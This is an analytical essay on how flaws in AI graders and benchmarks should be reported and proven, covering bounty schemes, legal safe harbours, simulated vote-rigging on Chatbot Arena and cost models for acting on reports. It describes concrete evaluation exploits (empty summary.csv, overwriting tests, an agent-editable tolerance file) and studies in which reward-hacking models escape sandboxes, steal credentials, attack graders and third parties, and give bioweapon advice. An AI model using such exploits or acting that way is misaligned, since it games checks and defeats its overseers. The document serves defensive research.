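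Neither safety programme lists flaws in graders, reward models or evaluations as something it covers. Under the safety bounty, OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and a specific remedy. A grader bug usually has a specific remedy, but its path to harm is less direct, through a misleading score or a habit that a model picks up in training. Outsiders also can't read a company's private graders, so its own staff and contractors are most likely to notice a flaw in them.

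The 50% threshold would be a poor rule for evaluation exploits. It suits an attack on a user, where an attacker needs a method that works reliably. An empty summary.csv passes the grader every time an agent submits one, which is enough to show that the flaw exists. An agent may submit one in only 1% of runs, but a rate far below 50% can still matter in training.

### A standard form for AI flaws

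*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors from 24 organisations, proposed a more general system. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They argue that researchers often don't know what to report, when or to whom, so many flaws go unreported and others reach only one of several affected companies.

Longpre and Appel's remedy starts with a standard AI Flaw Report. The reporter identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and adds tags to help with triage. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, they also recommend measuring how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. A described exploit could meet most of these requirements, since written steps are enough for someone else to try it.

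They also ask companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and to pay for reports of flaws unrelated to security. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports, pass them to everyone affected and set a date for publication. It would matter most for flaws they call transferable, which appear in several similar systems at once.

Companies have put parts of this proposal into practice. OpenAI's safety bounty covers more than security flaws, as Longpre and Appel recommended, although other pressures may explain that. OpenAI promised legal protection for research on model issues in its 2024 rules, before the proposal appeared. The CVE pilot coordinates reports between AI companies and software suppliers, but only for software vulnerabilities.

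### Where a reward-hack report can go

The lack of a shared channel for reporting evaluation exploits became clear in August 2026. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open AI models and makes software for training and testing them, found that publicly available models could get around the internet restrictions in common test environments. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* reports that the company warned several evaluation organisations, including METR and AISI, before publishing. The company also found and disclosed related vulnerabilities in other software, which the developers have since fixed.

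Prime Intellect writes that reward hacks "are not classic security vulnerabilities" and that the behaviour behind them is often desirable elsewhere. An agent that finds an unexpected way to reach the web is useful if its user wants it to do research. People learn about common reward hacks when they happen to see agents using them, and the company calls for "a broad exchange" so that others can repair their environments quickly. It doesn't say who should run that exchange or what evidence a report should contain.

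Prime Intellect's own bounty pays only for a genuine security risk that its team can verify, so a reward hack that only inflates a score would not qualify. The table shows how this and other schemes would handle a report of the summary.csv flaw.

| Scheme | What the reporter must provide | Would the summary.csv flaw qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE catalogue | Reasonable evidence of a flaw with a security impact | Probably not, because an empty file only inflates a score |
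| OpenAI's safety bounty | A reproducible attack, or signs of plausible and material harm | Not a listed category, and hard to fit under the case-by-case clause |
| OpenAI's private bio bounty | A working universal jailbreak | No |
| Prime Intellect's bounty | Enough detail to reproduce a genuine security risk | Only if it also let an agent do something dangerous |
| Longpre and Appel's flaw report | A description and steps to reproduce | The form would suit it, but their list of recipients doesn't name benchmark maintainers |
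| A public issue on the benchmark's own page | Whatever the maintainer asks for | Yes |

The last option reaches only one maintainer, and maintainers of other benchmarks with the same flaw may never hear of it. SWE-bench's leaked commit history, for example, also affected several related benchmarks, whose maintainers could have learned what to look for from a shared registry. Such a registry could accept some entries without a working exploit, since maintainers can often check for a described flaw in their own code.

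## The risks and costs of demonstrating an exploit

Outsiders who must demonstrate a flaw to prove it may be unable to run the grader, and they may break a company's rules or disrupt a public service if they try. Training a model to use an exploit can also teach it other behaviors.

### Graders that outsiders can't run

Anyone can download SWE-bench and try the conftest.py exploit on their own computer. AI companies keep their training graders and reward models private, so an outsider sees the finished model's answers but not the scores used to train it.

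Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe how limited access hampers people who test commercial models. Testers often need the model's internal probabilities, the version from before safety training, and a copy that stays the same during the study. Companies rarely provide these. Even a refusal is hard to interpret from outside, because a filter may have blocked the question, the model may have declined, or the website may have cut off the answer. Someone who sees a commercial model save an empty summary.csv has a similar problem. Training with a faulty grader may have caused this behavior, but an outsider can't tell which grader was at fault or whether the company still uses it.

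Published information helps little. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in 2025 for information about the model itself. The criteria in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) include whether outsiders can reproduce a company's capability tests and whether the company describes the objective of each training stage, but a company could meet both criteria without showing anyone a training grader.

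A company that insists on a working exploit will reject nearly every outside report about a private grader, true or not. It is easier for the reporter to write a test and the company to run it. The test can be as short as "Give the grader an empty file called summary.csv and it will return a pass." The company doesn't have to reveal its code, and a wrong guess about the grader wastes only a few minutes. Other companies can reuse the test. For example, Tiwari and colleagues found a reward model that gave a perfect score to a sentence containing no mathematics, and any company with a similar reward model could try that sentence. The drawback is that the reporter has to trust the company to run the test and act on the result.

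Employees can read the grader and run such a test themselves, but they may not have the computing power to show how the flaw would affect training.

### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

Many AI companies' terms of service forbid the kinds of testing that reveal a model's flaws, and let the company close a tester's account. Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

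This is good evidence that suspensions happen, but not of how often they happen. Longpre and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with people who had chosen to do such research, and they note that this excludes anyone the rules had deterred.

Two US laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. Violating either law can be a crime. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. However, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

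Someone who runs a public benchmark on their own machine faces little legal risk. The risk starts when a demonstration needs a company's model or website. For instance, to measure how often a commercial model uses an exploit, a researcher has to send it many tasks designed to elicit cheating. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service may ban "automatic data collection", and a company could read that ban as covering such a study.

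In their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms of service that forbid their work. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an appeal and reinstate accounts it had suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company can't promise protection from criminal prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues ask governments to provide that.

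Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model safety after reading an early draft. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated February 2025, does not cover adversarial testing of its models, although the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate address. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who, "in our sole determination", act in good faith, but this is the condition the proposal was most intended to remove. That same month, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

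In January 2026 HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise for companies to adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from its terms of service and agrees not to sue, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. The promise covers only the company's own systems, so it would not protect a researcher whose test agent broke into somebody else's website. HackerOne (2026) names Anthropic as a customer but doesn't say that Anthropic has adopted the promise.

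Researchers can also reduce the risk by limiting the demonstration. Under Anthropic's policy, they must not exploit a flaw further than is "minimally required" to prove it. For a grader bug, that would mean getting one wrong answer accepted on one task.

### Rigging Chatbot Arena in simulation

A public leaderboard is a harder case, because a live demonstration would corrupt rankings that people are using. Two research teams showed how to rig Chatbot Arena, and neither cast false votes on the site to do so.

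*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) studies a two-step attack. The attacker works out which model wrote each anonymous answer, then votes for the target model whenever it appears. For the first step, the researchers collected 50 answers per model to each of several hundred prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words in those answers. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most of the 22 models tested more than 95% of the time.

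Huang and colleagues simulated the second step on records of about 1.7 million past votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 false votes, and moving the model ranked 129th up four places took 381. The attacker also has to go through many comparisons in which the target doesn't appear. Counting those, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 206,000 comparisons, or 66 for every false vote. They write that moving a model up one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their results for the top five models, two such moves took 1,236 and 3,125 votes.

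*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the comparisons that Huang and colleagues' attacker skips. Chatbot Arena fits the scores of all models together. A vote against a close rival lowers the rival's score, which can put the target above it even if the target was not in that comparison. With 20,000 rigged votes and perfect knowledge of which model was which, this method raised a model about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included the target. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess the models' identities, the average gain was three to five places.

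Min and colleagues ran one check on the real site. They collected answers from three models through Chatbot Arena, and their classifier correctly identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers. This tested the part of the attack that a simulation was most likely to get wrong, and it did not affect the rankings.

Both teams warned the operators in August and September 2024, months before publishing. Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to rig the leaderboard. It already had bot detection, limits on how often a user could vote, and a filter that dropped votes if a model had revealed its name. While working with Huang and colleagues, it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from bots.

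Huang and colleagues also estimated what an attack would cost. On a site with no defences, the main expense is building the classifier, which costs about $440. If the site ignored votes on repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place would then cost about $6,900 if the site checked only prompts that led to a vote, or about $450,000 if it checked every prompt. An operator can use these estimates to decide which version of the rule to adopt.

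The simulations left out the live site's defences, so they show how many votes an attacker needs but not how many would get through. The operators could find out by letting a research team cast votes on the live site with its defences running, then deleting those votes before computing any scores.

### Whether a report can teach the exploit

AI developers train language models on web text, which may include published reports about exploits. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether text that discusses cheating, without giving examples of it, can change a model's behaviour.

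In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had a language model write two large sets of documents. One described a fictional world in which Anthropic's model Claude often exploits its reward, and the other a world in which it never does. They continued training several models on one set or the other, then tested them on tasks that gave an incentive to cheat.

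| Model | Before | After documents saying Claude cheats | After documents saying it never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the main series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, a small Claude model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The percentages are rates of reward hacking, and some of the criteria for it were loose. In one task, describing a painting in pretentious language could count as cheating. The results also varied by model. In the second-largest model, documents saying that Claude cheats did not increase cheating.

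A separate test more closely resembled a real evaluation exploit. The models wrote short Python programs, and the prompt included the grading code, with comments explaining how a program could overwrite the tests. After brief training in answer format, the Haiku model previously trained on text about cheating tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a Haiku model trained on neither set of texts. The model trained on text about cheating succeeded in 0.03% of cases, and the other models never succeeded. More realistic training afterwards reduced the rate to zero or nearly zero.

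Some of the milder effects survived that training. In another experiment, models that had read about cheating showed very little focus on reward after ordinary training, but much more than other models once a new training task rewarded cheating. Reading about cheating may therefore help a model learn to cheat faster later, even if its behaviour looks normal at first.

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post, argues from this experiment that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make those outcomes more likely. The experiment gives that argument only limited support. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens (pieces of words) of training text, as much as 59,000 bug reports of 1,000 tokens each. Hu and colleagues call the volume of text a key limitation and describe the work as preliminary. The documents also made claims about Claude's character,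 unlike a report that a grader never opens summary.csv.

The experiment did not compare a written description with working code. Code saves an attacker effort, but it saves a capable model much less than it used to, since coding agents such as BenchJack's can build exploits themselves. Withholding the code is a weak safeguard on its own, because a description precise enough for a maintainer to act on probably gives a current model most of what it needs to write the exploit.

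An agent with internet access might also find a published report during the evaluation, just as some agents have looked up published solutions. It could then learn the exploit from a single report, more directly than through training. The usual remedy is to tell the maintainer privately and publish after the repair, so that maintainers of other benchmarks can check for the same flaw.

### Side effects of training a model to cheat

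A scripted exploit changes no model. A training experiment does, and the change can extend well beyond the flaw under study.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large, Opus-class model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments in which they knew a model could cheat, to see what might have happened if Anthropic had made less effort to prevent reward hacking. The model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in those environments and then behaved much worse in new ones.

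Several of the new tests simulated real incidents from 2026. In one based on the Hugging Face breach, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, moved through a simulated computer cluster, tried to fetch the answer key and attempted to take control of the grader. In another, it attacked a third party's systems after describing them as real. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader rewarded it for doing so. The version before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

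The comparison supports Qi and colleagues' tentative conclusion that reward hacking in training helped cause the real incidents. A stronger comparison would use a model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments, because long training might change behaviour even if no cheating were possible. The result comes from 80 flawed environments and a lot of training, so it doesn't show that a short experiment with one faulty grader, such as those on logic puzzles or arithmetic, would have similar effects.

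Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. They warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal the problem. A laboratory that runs such an experiment therefore can't rely on its standard tests to show whether the resulting model is safe for other uses.

One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested in four settings. The training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the useful skills. In all four settings the models learned from written examples, so the results are less direct evidence about training that rewards a model's own attempts. Qi and colleagues recommend combining the method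 with attacks on the environments before training and monitoring during training.

Inoculation would spoil some demonstrations. If the prompt tells a model to cheat, the experiment can't show whether the model would have discovered the exploit by itself.

In its 2026 assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect such severe misalignment, and that it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward bad behaviour. Repairing or removing an environment, unlike running a training experiment, does not produce a badly behaved model that must be contained.

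### The case for demonstrating anyway

People have good reasons to ask for demonstrations, including that a reporter who tries an exploit and sees it fail will not report it by mistake. Anyone who edited SWE-bench's test files, for example, would see that exploit fail.

A demonstration can also show that a defence doesn't work. Min and colleagues tested several defences against their simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena. Suspending users who repeatedly declined to choose a winner removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A test for unusual voting patterns also caught their best attack, but when the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, detection fell to 20% and the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain. Discarding votes that contradicted past results still let their attacks gain six or seven places. An operator who had read only a description of vote rigging might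 have adopted the first defence and considered the problem solved.

Demonstrations can persuade people when arguments have failed, as the forged MD5 certificate did after years of warnings. They also sometimes reveal things that reading the code could not. It was easy to predict that a model trained on 80 flawed environments would cheat in them, but the attacks on outside systems were much harder to foresee.

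Most of the drawbacks of demonstrating an exploit come from particular methods. Testers can often use a method with fewer drawbacks, but it answers narrower questions.

| Safer demonstration | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the exploit on a downloaded copy, on one or two tasks | The flaw exists | Whether the official evaluation uses the same code |
| Let the company run the reporter's test on its private grader | The flaw exists in that grader | Whether the company reports the result honestly |
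| Replay an attack on recorded votes or scores | How far the ranking would move | Whether live defences would stop the attack |
| Search existing traces for the exploit | Whether a model has already used it | Cases that the search misses |
| Train a small model with no internet access, then delete it | Whether training can find the exploit | Whether a much larger model would behave the same way |

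The last row has no easy substitute if the question is about a frontier model. Only a developer can test how such a model responds to a flawed grader, and doing so requires training one on that grader and then containing a model that may be dangerous.

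## Who should bear the burden of proof, and for which response

People disagree about how much a reporter must prove before anyone acts on a described exploit. Some want to see it work first, while others think a sound argument is enough. A third view is that the proof required should depend on the response, so a plausible description may justify adding a missing check, but retiring a benchmark needs much stronger evidence.

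### Asking for a demonstration first

GitHub's bug bounty is an example of the strictest view because it requires a working exploit. GitHub tells reporters that one validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones, and complains that long theoretical narratives bury the finding.

The software maintainer who writes Adventures in Nodeland let through reports that deserved more doubt, and now repeatedly challenges an AI agent's conclusions before accepting that a vulnerability is real. But the maintainer is asking for a better argument, and an exploit is only one way to provide it.

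Some writers on AI risk make a similar argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. It objects that their theory lacks evidence and can't be falsified, and that the millions of people who use AI every day rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against them.

That dispute is about future systems that nobody can test yet. A report about a grader is usually much easier to check. If someone claims that an empty summary.csv passes, a test could disprove it within minutes. The complaint about unfalsifiable theories is therefore a good reason to ask for a testable prediction like this one, but only weakly supports asking for a finished exploit.

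Requiring a demonstration keeps out many false reports, but it also delays action on true ones. Models may already be using the flaw, as they were with SWE-bench's leaked history. For a company's private grader, the requirement would exclude reports from nearly every outsider.

### Acting on an argument alone

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their designers intend, doesn't wait for a demonstrated failure before rejecting a proposed training method. In *My research methodology*, he describes needing only a plausible story in which the method produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction, even if he doesn't think the story is likely.

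Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turn this into a game between a "builder", who proposes a method, and a "breaker", who describes how it could fail. In their example, an AI guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that tampers with the camera can look as good as one that protects the diamond.

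The builder proposes training the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using easy cases where people know the answer. The breaker replies that the AI could learn to give the answer a person watching the video would believe, even when it has information that the diamond is gone. An honest AI would give the same answers on the easy cases, so the training can't distinguish between the two. The breaker's description is enough to defeat the proposal, although nobody has trained anything.

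The builder may ask for more detail and try to show that the story is inconsistent, and the breaker must be able to make any vague step precise. Christiano found a mistake in one of his own stories this way. He had imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, then realised that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. A more realistic version avoided the contradiction, so he kept the objection. Careful argument can catch some errors without an experiment.

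Rejecting any method with a plausible failure suits early research, because rejecting an idea on paper does little harm, while using a bad one could be disastrous. Christiano and colleagues also worry that a method might fail too suddenly for anyone to develop a replacement. Withdrawing a benchmark already in use, however, disrupts everyone who relies on it. Almost every grader is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term, so applying the same rule to benchmarks would leave very few.

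Christiano doesn't treat argument as a substitute for experiments. He expects practical work to eventually need far more investment than theory, and thinks it may reveal failures nobody foresaw.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where this work began, now hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the structure a model acquires in training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that the method should work even when no failure has been observed. The method is still a research goal, but if it succeeds, it would replace a plausible story with a numerical estimate.

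### Producing evidence and persuading

Courts divide the burden of proof into two parts, as New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* explains. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence that a rational person, drawing every reasonable inference in your favour, could decide for you. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the question open.

A similar division would suit exploit reports. The reporter should first describe a flaw that, if the description is accurate, would let a wrong solution pass, but doesn't have to rule out every objection before someone checks the code. The maintainer should then answer the report, for example by pointing to a later script that rejects the empty file.

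American employment law works similarly. Once an employee makes an initial case of discrimination, the employer must produce evidence of a legitimate reason for its decision, but the employee still has to persuade the court.

In *Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State a Vulnerability*, software security engineer Alex Gaynor applies another legal test to security reports. A defendant can ask a court to dismiss a complaint that would not show a violation of the law even if every factual claim in it were true. Gaynor recommends asking whether a security report would show a vulnerability if all its claims were true, because many invalid reports are factually accurate but describe nothing the project promised to prevent.

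Benchmark maintainers make the equivalent of that promise when they state what the score should measure and what an agent may do. SWE-bench's maintainers could dismiss a report that agents can read earlier commits, but not one that agents can read later commits. If the rules are written down, a maintainer can check a report against them without running anything.

By default, the person who brings a claim bears the burden of persuasion. The US Supreme Court applied that rule in Schaffer v. Weast, where parents challenged a school's plan for their disabled child. JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling [US SC]* (2005) quotes the Court as saying that the rule has exceptions. The parents argued that the school should bear the burden because it held most of the relevant facts. The Court disagreed, partly because the law already gave parents access to evidence and to an expert.

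Someone who reports a flaw in a company's private grader lacks the means to demonstrate it. Once the company receives a plausible description, it should therefore have to run the reporter's test and provide the result, even if the reporter still has to make the case for an expensive repair.

The burden also changes when a developer wants others to rely on a score. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers write one for their next generation of systems and commit to not deploying future generations until a safety case has passed internal review. If a safety case cites a benchmark with a credible unresolved exploit, the developer should have to show that the score doesn't depend on the exploit, and it usually has the traces needed to check.

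An exploit that raises scores could make a safety case too optimistic, but only on some tests. It could hide a danger on a test where a high score means safe behaviour. If a safety case instead cites low scores to argue that a model can't do something dangerous, the exploit would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Internal review is a weak check because the developer judges its own argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also recommends sharing the safety case with governments and other outsiders, and starting work on it while the developer is still planning a training run, when a faulty grader is easiest to change.

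A reporter who accuses a named model of cheating should carry the burden of persuasion, and the evidence should come from that model's runs.

### Comparing the costs

Organisations that handle security reports weigh proof alongside other factors. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates repairs between reporters and software suppliers, declines reports that aren't credible. It is more likely to take on a credible case if the flaw would be very useful to attackers or could threaten public safety, according to its *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination*. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (a different body from CAISI), likewise treats evidence of exploitation and technical impact as separate factors.

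*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that when philosophers dismiss AI risk, it is often unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. Someone who calls an exploit "theoretical" may likewise mean either that it probably doesn't work or that it isn't worth fixing.

A simple model separates these two claims. Let

- *p* be the chance that the flaw is real and matters,
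- *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts,
- *F* the cost of fixing it,
- *D* the cost of demonstrating it, and
- *W* the loss from a real flaw while people wait for the demonstration.

Suppose for now that a demonstration always gives the right answer and that the fix always works. Ignoring the report then costs *pL* on average, and acting now costs *F*. Demonstrating first costs

*D* + *p*(*F* + *W*),

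because somebody pays for the demonstration in every case, but for the delay and the fix only if the flaw is real.

The following example measures everything in hours of work and uses invented numbers: *p* = 0.3, *D* = 20, *W* = 100 and *L* = 5,000.

| Choice | With a 10-hour patch | With a 2,000-hour replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the report | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Act now | 10 | 2,000 |
| Demonstrate first | 53 | 650 |

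The maintainer should make the patch at once, even though the flaw is probably either not real or not important. The maintainer should wait for a demonstration before replacing the whole benchmark, because replacing it on the report alone would be even worse than doing nothing.

Acting now and demonstrating first cost the same when

*F* = (*D* + *pW*)/(1 − *p*),

which is about 71 hours here. If a training run is using the grader and waiting costs 1,000 hours instead of 100, this rises to about 457 hours. A developer in the middle of a training run therefore has reason to make fairly expensive repairs without waiting for proof.

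Asking for a demonstration first makes more sense when the exploit is easy to build. Suppose a coding agent can build one with an hour of somebody's time, and the short wait loses only five hours. Demonstrating first then takes 5.5 hours on average, less than the ten-hour patch. As agents improve, it will become reasonable to ask for demonstrations more often. But the maintainer may be able to run the agent too, so the ease of building a demonstration doesn't settle who should do it.

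The model also oversimplifies by treating a demonstration as conclusive, when a proof of concept shows only that a flaw exists. Suppose the maintainer is 90% sure from reading the code that the flaw exists, and the chance that AI models would use it enough to matter is one in three. Then *p* is still 0.3. A successful exploit would raise it only to 0.33, and replacing the benchmark would take 2,000 hours, still more than the roughly 1,670 hours expected to be lost by leaving it alone. The maintainer would learn more by searching old traces for signs of use.

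### When a demonstration fails

A failed attempt to demonstrate an exploit doesn't prove that the report of it was wrong, though people often treat it as proof. Some real flaws take more than one attempt to exploit.

Suppose a demonstration succeeds for 60% of the flaws that are real and matter, and never for the others. Of 1,000 reports like the one in the example, 300 describe such flaws, and people demonstrate 180. The other 820 attempts fail, including 120 on such flaws. After a failure, the chance that the flaw is real and matters is 120/820, or about 0.15. The failure roughly halves *p*, but ignoring the report would still lose about 730 hours on average.

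The ten-hour patch is therefore still worth making. If the maintainer would patch after either result, the demonstration wastes time. For the 2,000-hour replacement, the result does affect the decision, and demonstrating first still has the lowest average total, although it rises from 650 to 998 hours. Real flaws that the demonstration missed account for 600 of those 998 hours.

An unreliable demonstration also makes immediate repair more attractive. With these numbers, acting now is the best option for any fix that takes less than about 780 hours, compared with 71 hours if the test were perfect. A maintainer who insists on a demonstration before a moderately long repair should therefore have good reason to think the demonstration would succeed if the flaw were real.

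A second failure would reduce *p* to about 0.06 if the two attempts were independent. Two runs of the same agent with the same instructions usually aren't independent, because they are likely to miss the same things.

A demonstration can also appear to succeed without proving the reported flaw. Seth Larson, who handles security reports for several open-source projects, writes in *The vulnerability might be in the proof-of-concept* that he often receives demonstration code that itself contains the vulnerability. Because that code also calls the project, the reporter blames the project. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software, warns that AI-written reports can include a convincing proof of concept while leaving out failed attempts and uncertainty.

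If one in ten false reports came with a misleading demonstration, the 1,000 reports would produce 180 genuine successful demonstrations and 70 misleading ones, so 72% would be genuine. That is much higher than 30%, but someone should still check the exploit before committing 2,000 hours to a replacement.

When an attempt fails because the agent couldn't find a way past the defences, the result is mostly evidence about that agent, so it also becomes less informative as models improve. If the exploit failed because the grader restores its test files, that explanation holds until somebody changes the code.

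Beliefs about what models can do have gone out of date quickly. In May 2025 Daniel Stenberg wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that curl had not received one valid security report made with AI help. About a year later, Valsorda (2026) judged language models as good as almost any security researcher in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. Both are experienced maintainers' impressions, not controlled measurements. Still, anyone who dismissed an exploit in 2025 because no model could build it would have had good reason to try again in 2026.

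A record of a failed attempt should therefore name the model, its tools, the time it had and the step at which it stopped, so that maintainers can repeat the attempt when a much stronger model appears. Until they do, *p* should gradually rise again from 0.15. It could pass 0.3, because the new model may be able to use a flaw that was too difficult for older ones.

### Judging a description by itself

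CERT/CC's *Report Credibility* advises analysts to presume that a report is credible and then look for reasons to reject it, on the grounds that some extra work on a bad report is better than rejecting a legitimate one. A working exploit is only one sign of credibility. Others are that the report is specific about what is affected and neither exaggerates nor understates the impact.

For evaluation exploits, five features make a description credible without a demonstration:

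- **It gives the exact location.** A file, a line or a named rule lets the maintainer look at the same thing as the reporter.
- **Someone else can check each step.** The report explains what the agent does, what the grader reads and why the grader then awards the score.
- **The flaw belongs to a known class.** If other graders have failed in the same way, the mechanism itself needs less proof.
- **It states the ability needed.** Editing a text file is within reach of any agent, while finding an unknown flaw in an operating system is not.
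- **It makes a prediction that could fail.** The reporter names an input and the score it should receive.

Two invented reports show the difference. In the first, someone writes that line 88 of a grader reads its error tolerance, the largest gap it allows between an answer and the correct number, from a file the agent can edit. An agent could set the tolerance to a million so that almost any number would pass. In the second, someone sends six pages warning that advanced models could manipulate the scoring environment, and demands that the maintainer withdraw the benchmark immediately. An attached script displays a score of 100%, but only because it replaces the grader's comparison function before the evaluation starts, which no agent could do.

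| Feature | Report on the error tolerance | Report on the scoring environment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact location | Line 88, used by 64 of 200 tasks | None |
| Steps to check | The agent edits the file, the grader reads it, and any number passes | No explanation of how an agent would reach the comparison function |
| Known class | A grader that trusts a file the agent can write, as in FrontierSWE | Several classes named, none linked to the code |
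| Ability needed | Editing a text file | "Advanced models" |
| Prediction | On task 17, the answer 0 passes with the edited file and fails without it | Scores "may be unreliable" |

The first report has no exploit attached and is much more credible. A maintainer can test its prediction in a few minutes, and if it fails, would probably find the reason, such as a later step that restores the file. The task count also limits the effect. If a system honestly solves 60% of the 64 exposed tasks, the flaw can add at most 12.8 points to its score. Whether any model has used the flaw is unknown, but the maintainer doesn't need to know that before moving the file out of the agent's reach.

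The benchmark could still have the serious flaw that the second report alleges. The maintainer should ask the reporter where the flaw is, and can reasonably take no further action without an answer.

The features can't be added into a score. A report that meets four of them but gives no location may be impossible to check, while one that omits only the ability needed may be easy to confirm. CERT/CC gives the same warning about its own indicators. It accepts a report outright if the supplier or an independent analyst confirms the flaw.

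Some of CERT/CC's indicators suit evaluations less well. CERT/CC is suspicious of a report that claims dire consequences from an easily found flaw, because people have usually already found the obvious flaws in established products. Many benchmarks have had far less scrutiny, so they can still contain flaws as obvious as τ-bench giving credit to an agent that does nothing.

CERT/CC also separates believing that a flaw exists from believing its claimed impact. A reporter who finds a real bug in one task and calls the whole benchmark worthless has overstated the bug's impact, but the maintainer should still fix the task.

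### Guesses, rivals and unpaid work

Nobody knows the cost model's *p* or *L*, but this hardly matters for quick repairs. The ten-hour patch takes less time than the 20-hour demonstration, so patching first is better than demonstrating first whatever *p* is, and better than ignoring the report as long as *p* is above 0.2%. For the 2,000-hour replacement, demonstrating first is best at any *p* between about 0.7% and 94%, assuming a perfect test.

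The guess for *L* matters more when the fix takes more work. With *p* at 0.3, ignoring the report has a lower expected loss in hours than demonstrating the exploit once *L* falls below about 2,170 hours. A maintainer can estimate how many points the exploit could add by counting the exposed tasks, but converting those points into hours of harm takes judgement, so two careful people could agree on the patch and disagree about whether to replace the benchmark.

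Maintainers can use the accuracy of past benchmark audits as a starting value for *p*, but it is too high for *p* as defined here, because a correct finding may not matter. They can improve their estimates by writing them down and checking them later. If only one in ten of the reports they rated at 30% proves important, they should lower the next estimate.

Another objection is that companies could use reports to attack rivals, either by flooding a rival's benchmark with plausible complaints or by announcing a flaw just after a rival reaches first place. The maintainer should ask reporters to declare competing interests, but having one doesn't make a report false, and the result of testing the prediction about task 17 doesn't depend on who wrote it.

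The choice of response can limit the damage from a malicious report. Moving a file harms nobody if the report is wrong. A public warning beside one company's score may harm that company even if the maintainer later removes the warning, so *F* should include that harm. A rival has much less to gain from a malicious report if the maintainer puts a neutral note on the affected tasks and then rescores every model in the same way.

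Developers whose models score well also have a reason to keep asking for more proof. A developer could dismiss a description because nobody has built the exploit, then dismiss a working exploit because no model has used it, and then dismiss a trace of a model using it because it shows only one run. Maintainers can prevent this by stating in advance what evidence would lead to each response and how soon they will decide.

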